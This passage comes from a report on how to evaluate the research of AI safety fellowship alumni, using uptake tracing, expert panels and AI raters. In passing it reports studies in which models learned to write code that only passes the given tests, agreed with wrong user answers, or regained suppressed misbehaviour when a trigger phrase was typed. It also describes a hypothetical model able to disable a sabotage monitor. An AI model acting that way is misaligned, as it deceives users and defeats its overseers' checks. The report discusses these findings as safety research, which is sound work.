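Use by outside researchers is easier to interpret. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reused three of the tasks from Wichers and colleagues on newer models. Neither Africa nor Holmes was an author of the alumni paper, but Africa had worked on the paper with Tan and Woodruff, so this check is not fully independent. The figures below are for a version of inoculation prompting that also mixes in clean examples.

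| Bad behavior after training | Model | Without inoculation | With inoculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code that only passes the given tests | Qwen | 96% | 5% |
| | Gemma | 99% | 5% |
| | OLMo | 87% | 6% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Qwen | 30% | 18% |
| | OLMo | 15% | 15% |
| Harassment in replies (score out of 100) | Qwen | 25 | 18 |
| | Gemma | 23 | 20 |
| | OLMo | 9 | 20 |

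The coding result held up very well. The sycophancy result held for one of two models, and harassment got worse in OLMo. Africa and Holmes also found that a user could bring back suppressed behavior by typing the training instruction. In one experiment with Qwen, this made 32% of answers misaligned. Their own version, which replaces the instruction with a new token that users can't type, cut the figure to 0.1%.

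*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a related weakness. Models trained with the inoculation prompt from Tan and Woodruff's paper still gave misaligned answers under some system prompts, including harmless ones. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea earlier in training and uses the original technique as a comparison.

An evaluator could reasonably conclude that the alumni paper's main coding result was sound and that the paper was useful enough for others to build on. Its role in Anthropic's decision to use the technique is unknown.

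### Downloads, employers and shared credit

Looking up which projects depend on a piece of code takes longer than collecting download counts, but it is more useful because downloads are often automated. Suppose four projects depend on Ruth's test set, and each project's automated checks install it 25 times a day. Those four projects produce 3,000 downloads a month, even if nobody has looked at a result in months.

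An author's employer can also drive adoption. The developer use of inoculation prompting described above is all at Anthropic, where two of the authors worked. A fellow with an equally good idea but no contacts inside a large company might have waited years for the same uptake. Adoption by an author's employer is still some evidence of quality, since colleagues are well placed to notice a method's flaws, but the evaluator should count it separately from adoption by organizations where no author worked. Contrastive activation addition does well on the second measure, with users at University College London, FAR AI and the University of Chicago.

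Uncredited use inside companies causes the opposite error. Engineers don't write footnotes for internal tools, and a company may have commercial reasons not to describe its training. If the company does publish something similar, as Anthropic did with its contrastive vectors, the evaluator has to decide whether it used the alumni's work or arrived at the same idea separately. A shared dataset or copied code would be good evidence of use. A general resemblance isn't, especially when both have a common ancestor. (Work that leaves no public trace at all needs other methods.)

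Evaluators also have to divide credit for uptake, since both the Fellows program and MATS could list the paper by Wichers and colleagues. Dividing it by number of authors would give the Fellows program 2/11 and MATS 5/11, but the first two authors were Fellows, and the formula can't show whether the idea came from them or from a senior coauthor. Mentors also bring contacts, so if a company tries a fellow's method because the mentor recommended it, the adoption is partly evidence of the mentor's standing. The evaluator can ask the user how they first heard of the work.

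Even well-documented use of a safety method can do harm. Panickssery and colleagues warned that people could misuse their method to steer a model toward harmful or biased output. A method can also have side effects when people use it as intended. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prompting sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic also had a model score the training environments for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0 to 100, on how much they might encourage power-seeking or attempts to influence the wider world. No environment scored above 18, which is reassuring, but the highest scores went to math problems that used an inoculation prompt. Uptake shows that people found a method worth using, but whether it made the world safer has to be judged separately.

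### Searching policy documents

Databases such as Overton and Altmetric search policy documents for references to research. They make it practical to check a whole cohort, but they can't find private briefings or laws that use an idea without citing its source. Like citation databases, they will probably miss many forum posts.

An evaluator can measure a database's coverage instead of taking it on trust. Suppose a database finds 12 policy documents that cite a cohort's work. A separate search by hand, through the websites of the most relevant agencies and institutes, finds 10, and 6 documents appear in both lists. The database found 6 of the 10 that the hand search found, so its coverage is about 60%. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is:

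12 × 10 / 6 = 20 documents

Together the searches found 16 documents, so about four are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both searches are more likely to find prominent documents, which inflates the overlap.

The evaluator then has to read the documents. If an alumna wrote the think tank report that cites her, that is self-citation. A consultation response that mentions her paper in a list of forty shows only that someone knew of it. The strongest evidence is a requirement that changed between drafts, along with an official who can explain why. Few alumni papers are likely to have such evidence. The evidence that people use contrastive activation addition and inoculation prompting consists entirely of papers and company reports.

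### How common uptake is

Both of these cases are exceptional, and there seems to be no published figure for how often anyone uses a typical alumnus's work. The closest evidence is the 2024 survey, in which 68% of MATS respondents had published alignment research. That is a loose upper limit on the share whose published alignment research others have used. One respondent worried about producing a LessWrong write-up only to "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion".

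Citation is the weakest level of uptake, and it is fairly common among MATS papers, at least a quarter of which have 59 or more citations. Citation counts don't show how many of the papers have been replicated or have changed what a developer does.

MATS also asked alumni about other impactful outcomes, and 20% of respondents named at least one. The published examples include starting a research organization and running conferences. These may matter more than most papers, but they aren't cases of other people using alumni research, so the 20% can't be used as an uptake rate.

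A program could estimate the share of its outputs that get used in about two weeks. Suppose an evaluator draws 40 outputs at random from the program's full list, spends two hours tracing each, and finds that 10 have some use stronger than a passing citation. The estimate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. If the evaluator then asks the people who wrote the other 30 outputs about users the search missed, and confirms such use for three of those outputs, the estimate rises to 33%.

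That range is too wide to compare cohorts, but it would show whether uptake is normal for alumni work or limited to a few famous papers. It would also give the program a fair baseline for judging individuals. If only a quarter of outputs have any traceable use after two years, an alumnus whose only paper has none is in the same position as most of the cohort.

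## Asking experts to score the research

An expert can judge whether a new paper's evidence supports its claims, even if the paper has no citations or users yet. But two experts who read the same piece of AI safety research often disagree about how good it is, so an evaluator has to plan for disagreement, mostly by using more raters than seems necessary.

Citation counts are a poor substitute for an expert panel when the group is small. In a case study from the REF, the UK's grading of university research, citations matched the panels' grades well only on measures of total strength for large teams. They matched poorly on quality per person for teams of every size.

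### Running the panel

The panel can read the same works that the evaluator traced for uptake (a random sample of alumni output plus each alumnus's best piece). It helps to mix in papers by people with similar experience who didn't attend the program. Without them, an average of 6 out of 10 could mean that the alumni are mediocre or that the raters are strict.

Before the raters read the works, the evaluator removes names, employers, acknowledgments and links that identify the authors. This won't always work, since AI safety is a small field and a rater may have already seen a paper on a forum. Each rater should note which works they recognized, so the evaluator can check whether those got higher scores.

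Raters shouldn't have mentored or employed the authors, or written papers with them. This rule excludes many of the best-qualified people, because a large program's mentors make up a fair share of the field's senior researchers. Two programs could get around the problem by scoring each other's alumni.

Each rater then scores soundness, originality and usefulness separately, without talking to the others. After studying conference reviews, Cortes and Lawrence similarly argued that clearer criteria would help reviewers assess the different facets of a paper. To score soundness, raters also need the code and enough time to run a check. Declan's first paper has a striking result and tidy graphs, but a rater who tries fifty new prompts will probably start to doubt the result.

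The scale should describe what each grade means, as on the mentor form. The European Research Council, for example, has asked outside experts to grade finished projects it had funded, on a scale from a scientific breakthrough down to no appreciable contribution.

Raters can also compare works in pairs. A strict rater and a lenient one may give very different scores but still prefer the same paper, so comparisons remove the effect of leniency. The usual way to turn them into a ranking is to give each work a strength *s* and assume that:

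chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. If raters prefer A to B three times out of four, for example, the gap in strength is ln 3, or about 1.1. Forty works make 780 possible pairs, but 200 comparisons are enough to compare each work with ten others. Even the top-ranked paper may be bad, so it's best to collect a score for each work as well. It's also best to let raters call two works equal.

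Raters score alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then rescore in private. The evaluator keeps both sets of scores. For raters who never spoke to each other, the evaluator reports how often they agreed before and after the discussions, along with the rate of agreement expected by chance.

### The TASTE study

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most relevant test of this procedure. Baig was an Anthropic Fellow and the other two worked at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, so they first needed human judgments they could trust.

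The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic fellowship, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out questions that might have led to them. The team discarded questions that were too vague or gave away the original idea, and added some of its own. Claude then wrote new proposals to answer the final 45 questions, and the team kept three for each, or 135 in all.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant an idea that a MATS or Anthropic fellow might pitch over lunch, and 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time researcher. Raters also marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four raters for each question then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before rescoring.

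Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one rater's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two raters in the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

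Across all judgments in the study, agreement fell slightly after discussion, to about what guessing would produce. The headline result, a rise from 53% to 68%, compares all judgments before discussion with only the strongly confident ones afterward.

Even the rise from 59% to 68% among confident judgments could be chance. It is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, and more if the comparisons aren't independent. The gap between confident judgments and the rest after discussion is much larger than nine points. One plausible explanation is that talking to a colleague taught people which of their judgments to trust, without improving the judgments much.

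Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging scores would work as well as discussion. They averaged each confident rater's original score with their partner's, and agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than before. They took this as a sign that discussion adds something new, though the comparison used only 44 cases.

### How selecting clear cases gave 77%

Baig and colleagues' 77% figure for expert performance comes from a much smaller set of judgments. They kept a pair of proposals only if one rater was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Most of the pairs compared proposals written for different questions. These criteria left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. In the remaining 92 pairs, other raters' scores agreed with that first rater's preference 77%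 of the time.

The filters removed nearly all the comparisons. Among proposals for the same question, only 18 of the 285 comparisons made after discussion (6%) had both strong confidence and a two-point gap. Among proposals for different questions, only 135 of 8,511 (1.6%) did. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the final 92 pairs. The result also depends on which pairs the limit removed, and ranged from 70% to 82% when the removal was random.

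This selection makes sense for testing AI models, because a test needs questions with fairly clear answers. But a panel that scores a cohort can't discard 94% of its judgments, because most alumni would end up without a score. An evaluator should expect agreement closer to 53% than to 77% if the works are as similar as these proposals were.

### Why the raters disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

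| Main cause | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations about the evidence, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
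| Other | 19% |

Better procedure could probably remove the 37% of disagreements that came from misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions and missing background. Raters in *TASTE* had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total.

Scoring the three qualities separately would help with the disagreements over weights. In one discussion, a rater favored a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. They might well have given it the same scores for originality and usefulness, and an evaluator would then have seen that they differed only about how much each quality matters.

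Experts should agree more about finished work than about planned work, mainly because they should disagree less about how an experiment will turn out once somebody has run it. Experts are bad at forecasting results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers in language processing and had groups of five predict which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The groups' majority vote was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than guessing.

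Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. Chance agreement is this high because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

A good proposal can also lead to a poor paper. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes two studies in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. A panel assessing alumni's research should therefore score results where they exist, and score plans only for people who haven't finished anything.

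A finished paper takes longer to read than a 250-word proposal, its authors are easier to identify, and a rater may know how the field received it. But raters will find it easier to agree about a cohort whose papers range from careless to excellent than about the TASTE proposals, which were unusually alike. One model wrote all the proposals, several rounds of filtering removed the weak ones, and 72% of the scores were a 2 or a 3.

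### How many raters to use

The mentor section gave a formula for the reliability of an average of several raters, which psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula. Rearranging it gives the number of raters *k* needed to reach a target reliability *R* when a single rater has reliability *r*:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*)/(*r*(1 − *R*))

With *r* at 0.2 and a target of 0.8, this is (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2), or 16 raters for each work.

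Studies like TASTE report how often raters agree about which of two works is better. This isn't the same as reliability, but if scores follow a bell curve, two raters with reliability *r* will agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Reliability of one rater | Agreement on pairs | Raters needed for 0.7 | Raters needed for 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 53% | 21 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 10 | 16 |
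| 0.3 | 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3 | 4 |

The 53% agreement in TASTE corresponds to a reliability of about 0.1, though with so few comparisons the true figure could be from zero to about 0.25. Reliability would be higher if the works varied more in quality. If the differences in quality were twice as large and raters made the same errors, a reliability of 0.1 would become 0.31, and ten raters would be enough instead of 36.

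Few programs can afford even ten raters for every paper, but they need that many only to judge individual works. Suppose a program can pay for 160 ratings, quality has a standard deviation of 1 across works, and a single rater's reliability is 0.2.

| Works scored | Raters for each | Reliability of each work's score | Standard error of the cohort average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
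| 40 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Scoring as many works as possible once each is the best way to estimate a cohort's average, but deciding whether one person's paper is excellent requires many raters on that paper. Four raters per work is a reasonable compromise, and they can split into two pairs for separate discussions.

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. Ten people who trained at the same organization may share blind spots, which would make their average look more reliable than it is. The evaluator should apply the formula to scores from before the discussions, since raters who have talked to each other are no longer independent.

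### Agreement among conference and grant reviewers

The NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, give a better idea of what to expect for finished work. Cortes and Lawrence report that the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* reports that the 2021 correlation was 0.575 before reviewers discussed the papers and 0.586 after. If each committee had three reviewers, these figures imply a reliability of about 0.3 for a single reviewer, and a panel would need nine or ten reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8.

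Discussion again did almost nothing to increase agreement between reviewers who hadn't discussed the paper together. For 24 of the 882 papers in the 2021 experiment, each committee was unanimous, but one accepted the paper and the other rejected it. Full agreement within one panel therefore doesn't show that another panel would reach the same decision.

The 2014 data may show some of the same effect. Cortes and Lawrence's model of the scores implies a reliability of 0.50 for one reviewer, which they treat as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. The gap may have arisen because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which made them look more reliable than they were.

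The 2021 committees disagreed about 23% of papers. They would have disagreed about 35% if they had accepted the same share at random. They agreed much less about which papers were the very best. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A small panel will therefore probably miss some of a cohort's best work.

When the 2021 organizers asked coauthors to rank the papers they had written together, the coauthors also disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Letting alumni choose their best paper is therefore a reasonable way to decide what the panel reads, but they may choose the wrong one.

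Grant reviewers, who judge research plans, seem to agree even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had reviewers assess the same set of applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement about the applications' quality.

High agreement wouldn't prove that a panel was right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. They also see some benefit in inconsistency, since reviewers who all make the same mistake will reject the same kind of paper every time. In AI safety, for example, a panel of experimentalists might mark down every theoretical paper.

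### Research plans and funders' reviews

MATS already has people grade its fellows' research plans. In winter 2023-24 it paid alumni to do this, and the median grade was 76 out of 100.

| Part of the plan | Points available | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model, or which risk the work addresses | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change, or how the work would reduce it | 40 | 32 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 |

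MATS concluded that most fellows could form and present a research plan well. That is fair, but 60 of the 100 points are for explaining why the work matters. Ruth and Declan could write equally good plans and differ only later, in how carefully they test their results. The graders were also alumni of the program they were helping to assess, and MATS used the grades to help decide who got an extension.

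Fellows also presented their findings at a symposium, where the audience gave the talks an average score of 86 out of 100. Each talk received 15 evaluations on average. If a single evaluation had a reliability of 0.2, the average of 15 would have a reliability of 0.79, which is higher than most panels could reach. But the audience included other fellows and MATS staff, everyone knew who was speaking, and 20 of the 100 points were for style.

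MATS changed the rubric, so later cohorts' grades can't show whether plans are improving. MATS compares only fellows' rankings within each cohort, and those rankings have little relation to mentors' ratings or later publications.

Written plans are harder to grade now that AI can write them. MATS gave some applicants for its summer 2026 cohort a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of the group that exceeded expectations. In a blinded expert review reported in *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI-written proposals came closest to real papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. Raters should therefore score presentation separately, so that it has less effect on the other scores.

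Funders also review fellows' plans, but publish little about how they do it. Of the 42 fellows from winter 2023-24 who asked the Long-Term Future Fund to support their extension, 30 succeeded. MATS treated such funding as an outside evaluation of the research. The funder's decision is independent of the mentor, but a yes or no doesn't show whether a plan was outstanding or barely good enough.

Coefficient Giving's unpublished reviews of MATS may be much more informative, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers read alumni papers, how many people scored each one or how often they agreed. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit noted that a grantmaker's job is to find the best available grant, which is related to but different from measuring a program's impact. Coefficient Giving could help other evaluators by publishing its scoring method and agreement rates, even if it kept the scores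 private.

### AI models as raters

An AI model can read a hundred papers in an afternoon, so a program could use one to score every alumnus's work if its scores were reliable. On the 92 clear pairs in TASTE, models matched the experts' preferences between 41% and 60% of the time. Only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did better than guessing would normally allow, and only narrowly. It scored 48% when set to think briefly and 60% at its highest setting.

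Baig and colleagues found two causes of the poor results. Some models gave different answers when the order of the same two proposals was reversed, with their probabilities shifting by up to 25 percentage points on average. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had been written for the same question.

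Showing models examples of the experts' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model trained on one panel's scores could therefore reproduce that panel's tastes.

Models seem much better at predicting citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, gave models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other. GPT-5.4 picked the more cited paper 81.6% of the time, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 82.7%. But *TastyBench* found that models from late 2025 were poor at predicting how quickly 38 papers would gather citations.

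The difference probably comes from both the choice of papers and the models. All 38 papers in TastyBench were about the same narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, so they were harder to tell apart. Papers from a training cohort whose mentors share an agenda are more like that set. Even a model that predicted citations perfectly would have all the flaws of citations as a measure of research quality.

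Training also helped models predict which ideas work. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. On the 45 pairs that the experts also judged, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. On the full test set, it was right 77% of the time, while models without the training did no better than guessing. The trained system was also just as accurate when the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which might sway human raters.

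These results are already dated, because newer models are much stronger at some parts of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models and 24 human experts design experiments to solve eight machine learning problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the model could check its score on every problem as it worked, and alumni's papers have no such score.

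Kanke's results for equally recent models are less impressive. Six models each proposed five experiments based on a recent paper and ranked them before anyone ran them. Their top choices matched the favorites of a panel of three AI auditors more often than chance, but there was no evidence that they did better than the first experiment each model wrote down. Kanke also cites work showing that models asked to judge whether proposals are sound are strongly biased toward approval.

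MATS already uses AI to grade applications. When an applicant whom mentors ranked was compared with one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher AI-graded score about 62% of the time. This figure may understate how useful the score is, because the comparison mostly covered applicants who had already scored well enough to reach the final stage.

For now, AI is most useful for checks that a person can verify. In Kanke's study, a fresh machine reran each experiment's evaluation before the auditors judged it. An evaluator could have an AI agent rerun the evaluations in alumni papers and report any number that doesn't match the paper's, so that human raters have the results before they score soundness.

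A program that also wants to use AI scores should first test the model against its expert panel's scores. Suppose the panel has scored 40 papers, and in 60 pairs of those papers one is clearly better. The evaluator asks the model to pick the better paper in each pair, showing the pair in both orders, and counts a changed answer as wrong. If the model agrees with the panel on 45 pairs, its accuracy is 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That would be accurate enough to help choose which of the remaining papers the experts should read, but not to score an individual alumnus.

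## Finding work that leaves no public record

Citations, traces of use and expert panels all depend on work being visible outside the team. Of 101 AI Safety Camp participants, 19 had written about AI but not published, so a search limited to publications would have missed them. Other alumni write nothing that a search could find. An evaluator who scores them as zero treats missing information as poor research, which most hurts people with secretive employers or slow research topics.

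### Contributions that the usual signals miss

Suppose Ruth joins an AI company's security team. She finds that a model can disable the company's sabotage monitor, and the company fixes the flaw before release. Her report explains how to attack similar monitors elsewhere, so the company doesn't publish it. This may be her best research, but her paper count for the year is zero. A researcher doing classified work at a government institute can be in the same position.

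Some researchers choose not to publish because they think publishing would do harm, for example by helping people get around a safeguard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, has at times kept its research private by default.

Abandoned projects can also be valuable. Suppose Samir spends six weeks on a new way to detect lies in a model's activations, finds that a much simpler method works just as well, and tells four teams that were planning to try the same thing. If two of them would otherwise have spent six weeks each on it, he has saved them twelve weeks of work. Results like his should be common if, as leogao claims in *leogao's Shortform*, most plausible-sounding techniques don't work and most others only look good next to a weak baseline. But leogao also warns that a good idea can take many tries, so Samir may have talked four teams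 out of something that would have worked. Anyone assessing his contribution has to consider how thorough his tests were, as well as how much time he saved.

Tools, advice and supervision often improve papers published under someone else's name. The UK's national research assessment accepts software and datasets, but universities rarely submit them. According to Times Higher Education's *UK HEIs must embrace the REF's invitation to improve research culture*, about 70% of researchers say software is fundamental to their work, but only 11 of the 186,000 outputs in the last round were software and 31 were data.

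Theoretical work may leave no public record because it takes so long. *Richard Ngo*, the MATS page for one mentor's research stream, says fellows have a lot of freedom as long as they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. One recent project treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game, with partly conflicting interests. A fellow could make real progress on a project like that for two years without producing a paper.

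The rules for the next UK assessment, REF 2029 (2025), allow more time for slow work. A university can usually claim research that appears up to two years after the researcher left, but the limit is five years for books and other long projects. An evaluator of alumni could likewise decide in advance to check theorists again after five years.

Judging everyone by papers could also affect what alumni choose to study. One commenter on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* described the better-funded and more tractable research areas as an example of the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. Another partly agreed, but said that people in those areas could still choose questions closer to the hard part of the problem.

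### The late-2025 argument about legible projects

Kidd's *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* (2025) argued that the field gives too little status to founders and people who build programs, compared with researchers and prolific writers. The discussion underneath turned to whether MATS fellows were getting better. Kidd said that they were, and that mentor ratings, placements and coding scores had consistently risen. (Mentor ratings had in fact dipped in cohort 8.0.)

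Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, thought it was obvious that the median fellow had become worse. He attributed the rising ratings to a change in the mentors. Kidd called mentors' growing focus on research execution "a feature, not a bug", and added that many of the mentors Habryka admired seemed to have the same priorities and to think that people could learn strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka accepted that people often can, but was pessimistic about recruiting anyone who didn't care deeply about existential risk.

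One MATS mentor cared less about fellows' views on risk than about whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works, and thought most projects at the latest poster showcase looked shallow. The mentor wrote that even if mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows' careers "will benefit most from legible projects". The mentor had spent most of a 2017 internship with the researcher Owain Evans sitting and thinking about AI safety, which produced some blog posts but nothing very legible. The mentor believed the internship had encouraged deeper thinking later on, but found it hard to say how much credit it deserved.

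Kidd's defense of research execution was an earlier reply to Habryka, so it doesn't answer the mentor's point. A fellow can execute an experiment very well and still have chosen a shallow question. The three measures Kidd cited probably wouldn't show that the question was shallow, except perhaps the mentor ratings, and only if the mentor valued depth.

Some evidence suggests that fellows have a reason to produce legible work. MATS designed its extension partly to help them produce "legible, high-quality output", and one commenter thought that competition for extension funding left fellows little time to discuss strategy. Kidd replied that 75% of fellows in the previous program had received an extension, so the pressure might not be very strong. Employers also prefer a trusted colleague's endorsement to publications, which weakens the mentor's claim, at least for fellows whose mentors the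 employers know well. A fellow with a lesser-known mentor probably does need the paper.

For the most recent cohort, the mentor picked people who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling they had to produce anything. Counting their papers a year later would probably make the group look like a failure, whatever they had learned. But it would also be hard to tell them apart from people who had spent three months doing very little.

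### Whether public work deserves extra weight

The difficulty of finding private work is one reason to give public work more credit. Other people can also check public work and build on it, and writing up an argument often exposes holes that its author missed. In a discussion of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, one commenter was skeptical of funding people who never post their research unless they had already done good alignment work. REF 2029 defines research as something "effectively shared", but a confidential report counts if the author has delivered it to the organization it was for.

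Publishing makes most research more useful. If Ruth's test set is public, ten companies can use it instead of one. The evaluator should reflect this in the usefulness score. But publishing doesn't make an experiment sounder. Declan's first paper was public from the start, and its main effect still turned out to be wrong when a student finally reran the experiment. An evaluator who scores usefulness and uptake, then adds a general bonus for publication, is counting the same advantage twice. Publishing a result that would help attackers could also make the work less useful for safety.

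The evaluator does usually know less about private work, because fewer people have read it. This is a reason to move its score toward the average, not toward zero. If private and public work are equally good on average, the best estimate of a piece's quality is:

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose the average score is 6 out of 10, four raters give a public paper a mean score of 8, and one reviewer gives a private report an 8. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.2, as in the panel example, four have a reliability of 0.5, and the estimates are 7.0 for the paper and 6.4 for the report. If both had scored 4, the estimates would be 5.0 and 5.6, and the report would rank higher. In both cases, the report's estimate is closer to the average because it had only one rater, not because it is private.

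The best remaining argument for giving public work a bonus is that if private work earned the same credit, some people would stop writing up their work, and everyone else would lose the chance to learn from it. A program may well want to reward publication for this reason, but it should do so with prizes or funding rather than higher quality scores.

### Asking alumni and their colleagues

The easiest way to find work with no public record is to ask each alumnus for their most important research contribution during the observation window, whether or not it's public. Half a page is enough to explain what the work was, which part they did, who used it and what would probably have happened without it.

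The request should include examples, such as an internal tool, a project they were right to drop, or advice that changed an experiment, because simply allowing such work isn't enough to get people to submit it. The University of Bristol's *Improving how non-traditionally submitted research outputs are evaluated* reports that 97.6% of outputs in the UK's 2021 assessment were scholarly publications, because universities doubted that panels would judge anything else fairly. Their doubts may have been unfounded, since Perry-Kessaris, in *‘Diversity’ of outputs in Law REF2029 submissions*, cites a finding that other kinds of output earned the top grade about as often. However, universities may have submitted only their best software and exhibitions, so the comparison doesn't show that typical ones would do as well.

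A colleague then confirms the claim. The UK assessment uses a similar method for impact, meaning changes that research causes outside universities. REF 2029 (2025) counts preventing harm as impact, along with expert advice that draws on the university's research. Each case needs evidence from outside the university and has to show that the effect would have been absent or much smaller without the research. It is worth asking a colleague of Ruth's whether her work made that much difference, which they may be able to answer without revealing how the attack worked.

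AI safety research has already been through this process. The REF 2021 case study *AI* covers alignment, policy and governance, and draws on work that eight researchers, including Nick Bostrom and Allan Dafoe, did from 2013 to 2020. But these case studies assess a department's research as a whole, so an evaluator of alumni would also have to work out what each person contributed.

Covering 60 alumni takes 110 hours, with half an hour for each nomination, a 20-minute call with each colleague and an hour of the evaluator's time per case. Colleagues may be friends of the alumnus or hope for a favor in return, so the evaluator can ask for three names and choose one, ideally somebody who used the work or argued against it. Some people will still exaggerate, and some won't recognize their best contribution until years later, as the mentor's internship suggests.

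Because nominations show people's best work, it's fair to compare one group's nominations with another's, but not with a random sample of papers.

### Reading confidential work

A colleague can confirm that a piece of work mattered, but is rarely a neutral judge of whether it was sound. So the evaluator also needs a neutral reviewer who has permission to read the work.

The UK's 2021 research assessment, REF 2021, shows that confidential work can be assessed. Under its guidance, universities could black out parts of a case study or mark all of it as not for publication. Panel members worked under confidentiality agreements and on secure systems. According to guidance hosted by King's College London, universities could also submit case studies that only people with national security clearance could read, if they asked the assessment's director in advance. Panel chairs could keep commercially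 sensitive material from particular members.

If an alumnus works at an AI company, the reviewer could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the report at the company's office, and send the evaluator only the scores for soundness, originality and usefulness. Many companies will refuse, because a training program has little to offer in return for the legal work and the risk of a leak. A company that agrees may choose which documents the reviewer sees, and the reviewer may be a former employee who shares the company's assumptions.

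Outsiders can't check these scores. But the evaluator can check how generous the reviewer is in the same way as for mentors, by having the reviewer score five public papers that the expert panel has already scored.

For dangerous results, it's better to have someone who already has access score them than to show them to another person. Even a list of which alumni work on which weaknesses could help an attacker, so the evaluator should store the scores without the descriptions.

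### Recording what nobody could see

Some work will remain out of reach. The evaluator's spreadsheet needs a way to record this that can't be confused with a low score.

| Entry | When to use it |
| --- | --- |
| Score | A qualified reviewer has read the work |
| Confirmed but not scored | A colleague says the work mattered, but no reviewer could read it |
| Not observable | The alumnus does research, but nobody could confirm any details |
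| None | The alumnus did no research in the window |

The UK assessment is stricter. Under REF 2029, a university that submits too few case studies gets an "unclassified" grade for each missing one. This rule is reasonable for universities because they know how many case studies they need and have years to prepare them, but it would be unfair to an alumnus whose employer won't let anyone see the work.

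A "not observable" category allows somebody who has done nothing to claim that their work is secret. The evaluator will catch some of these people by asking a colleague. The evaluator should also publish the number of "not observable" entries next to each group's average, so that readers can see how much of the group's work is missing.

### Two groups with equal research quality

Suppose two groups of 50 alumni each produce 100 pieces of research, two per person. Quality averages 6 out of 10 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The open group mostly works at universities and nonprofits, and publishes 80% of its work. The closed group mostly works at companies and government institutes, and publishes 30%. In both groups, whether a piece gets published doesn't depend on its quality.

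The open group has 80 papers and the closed group has 30, so counting papers makes the open group look more than two and a half times as productive. The share of people with at least one paper, 96% in the open group and 51% in the closed group, is also misleading.

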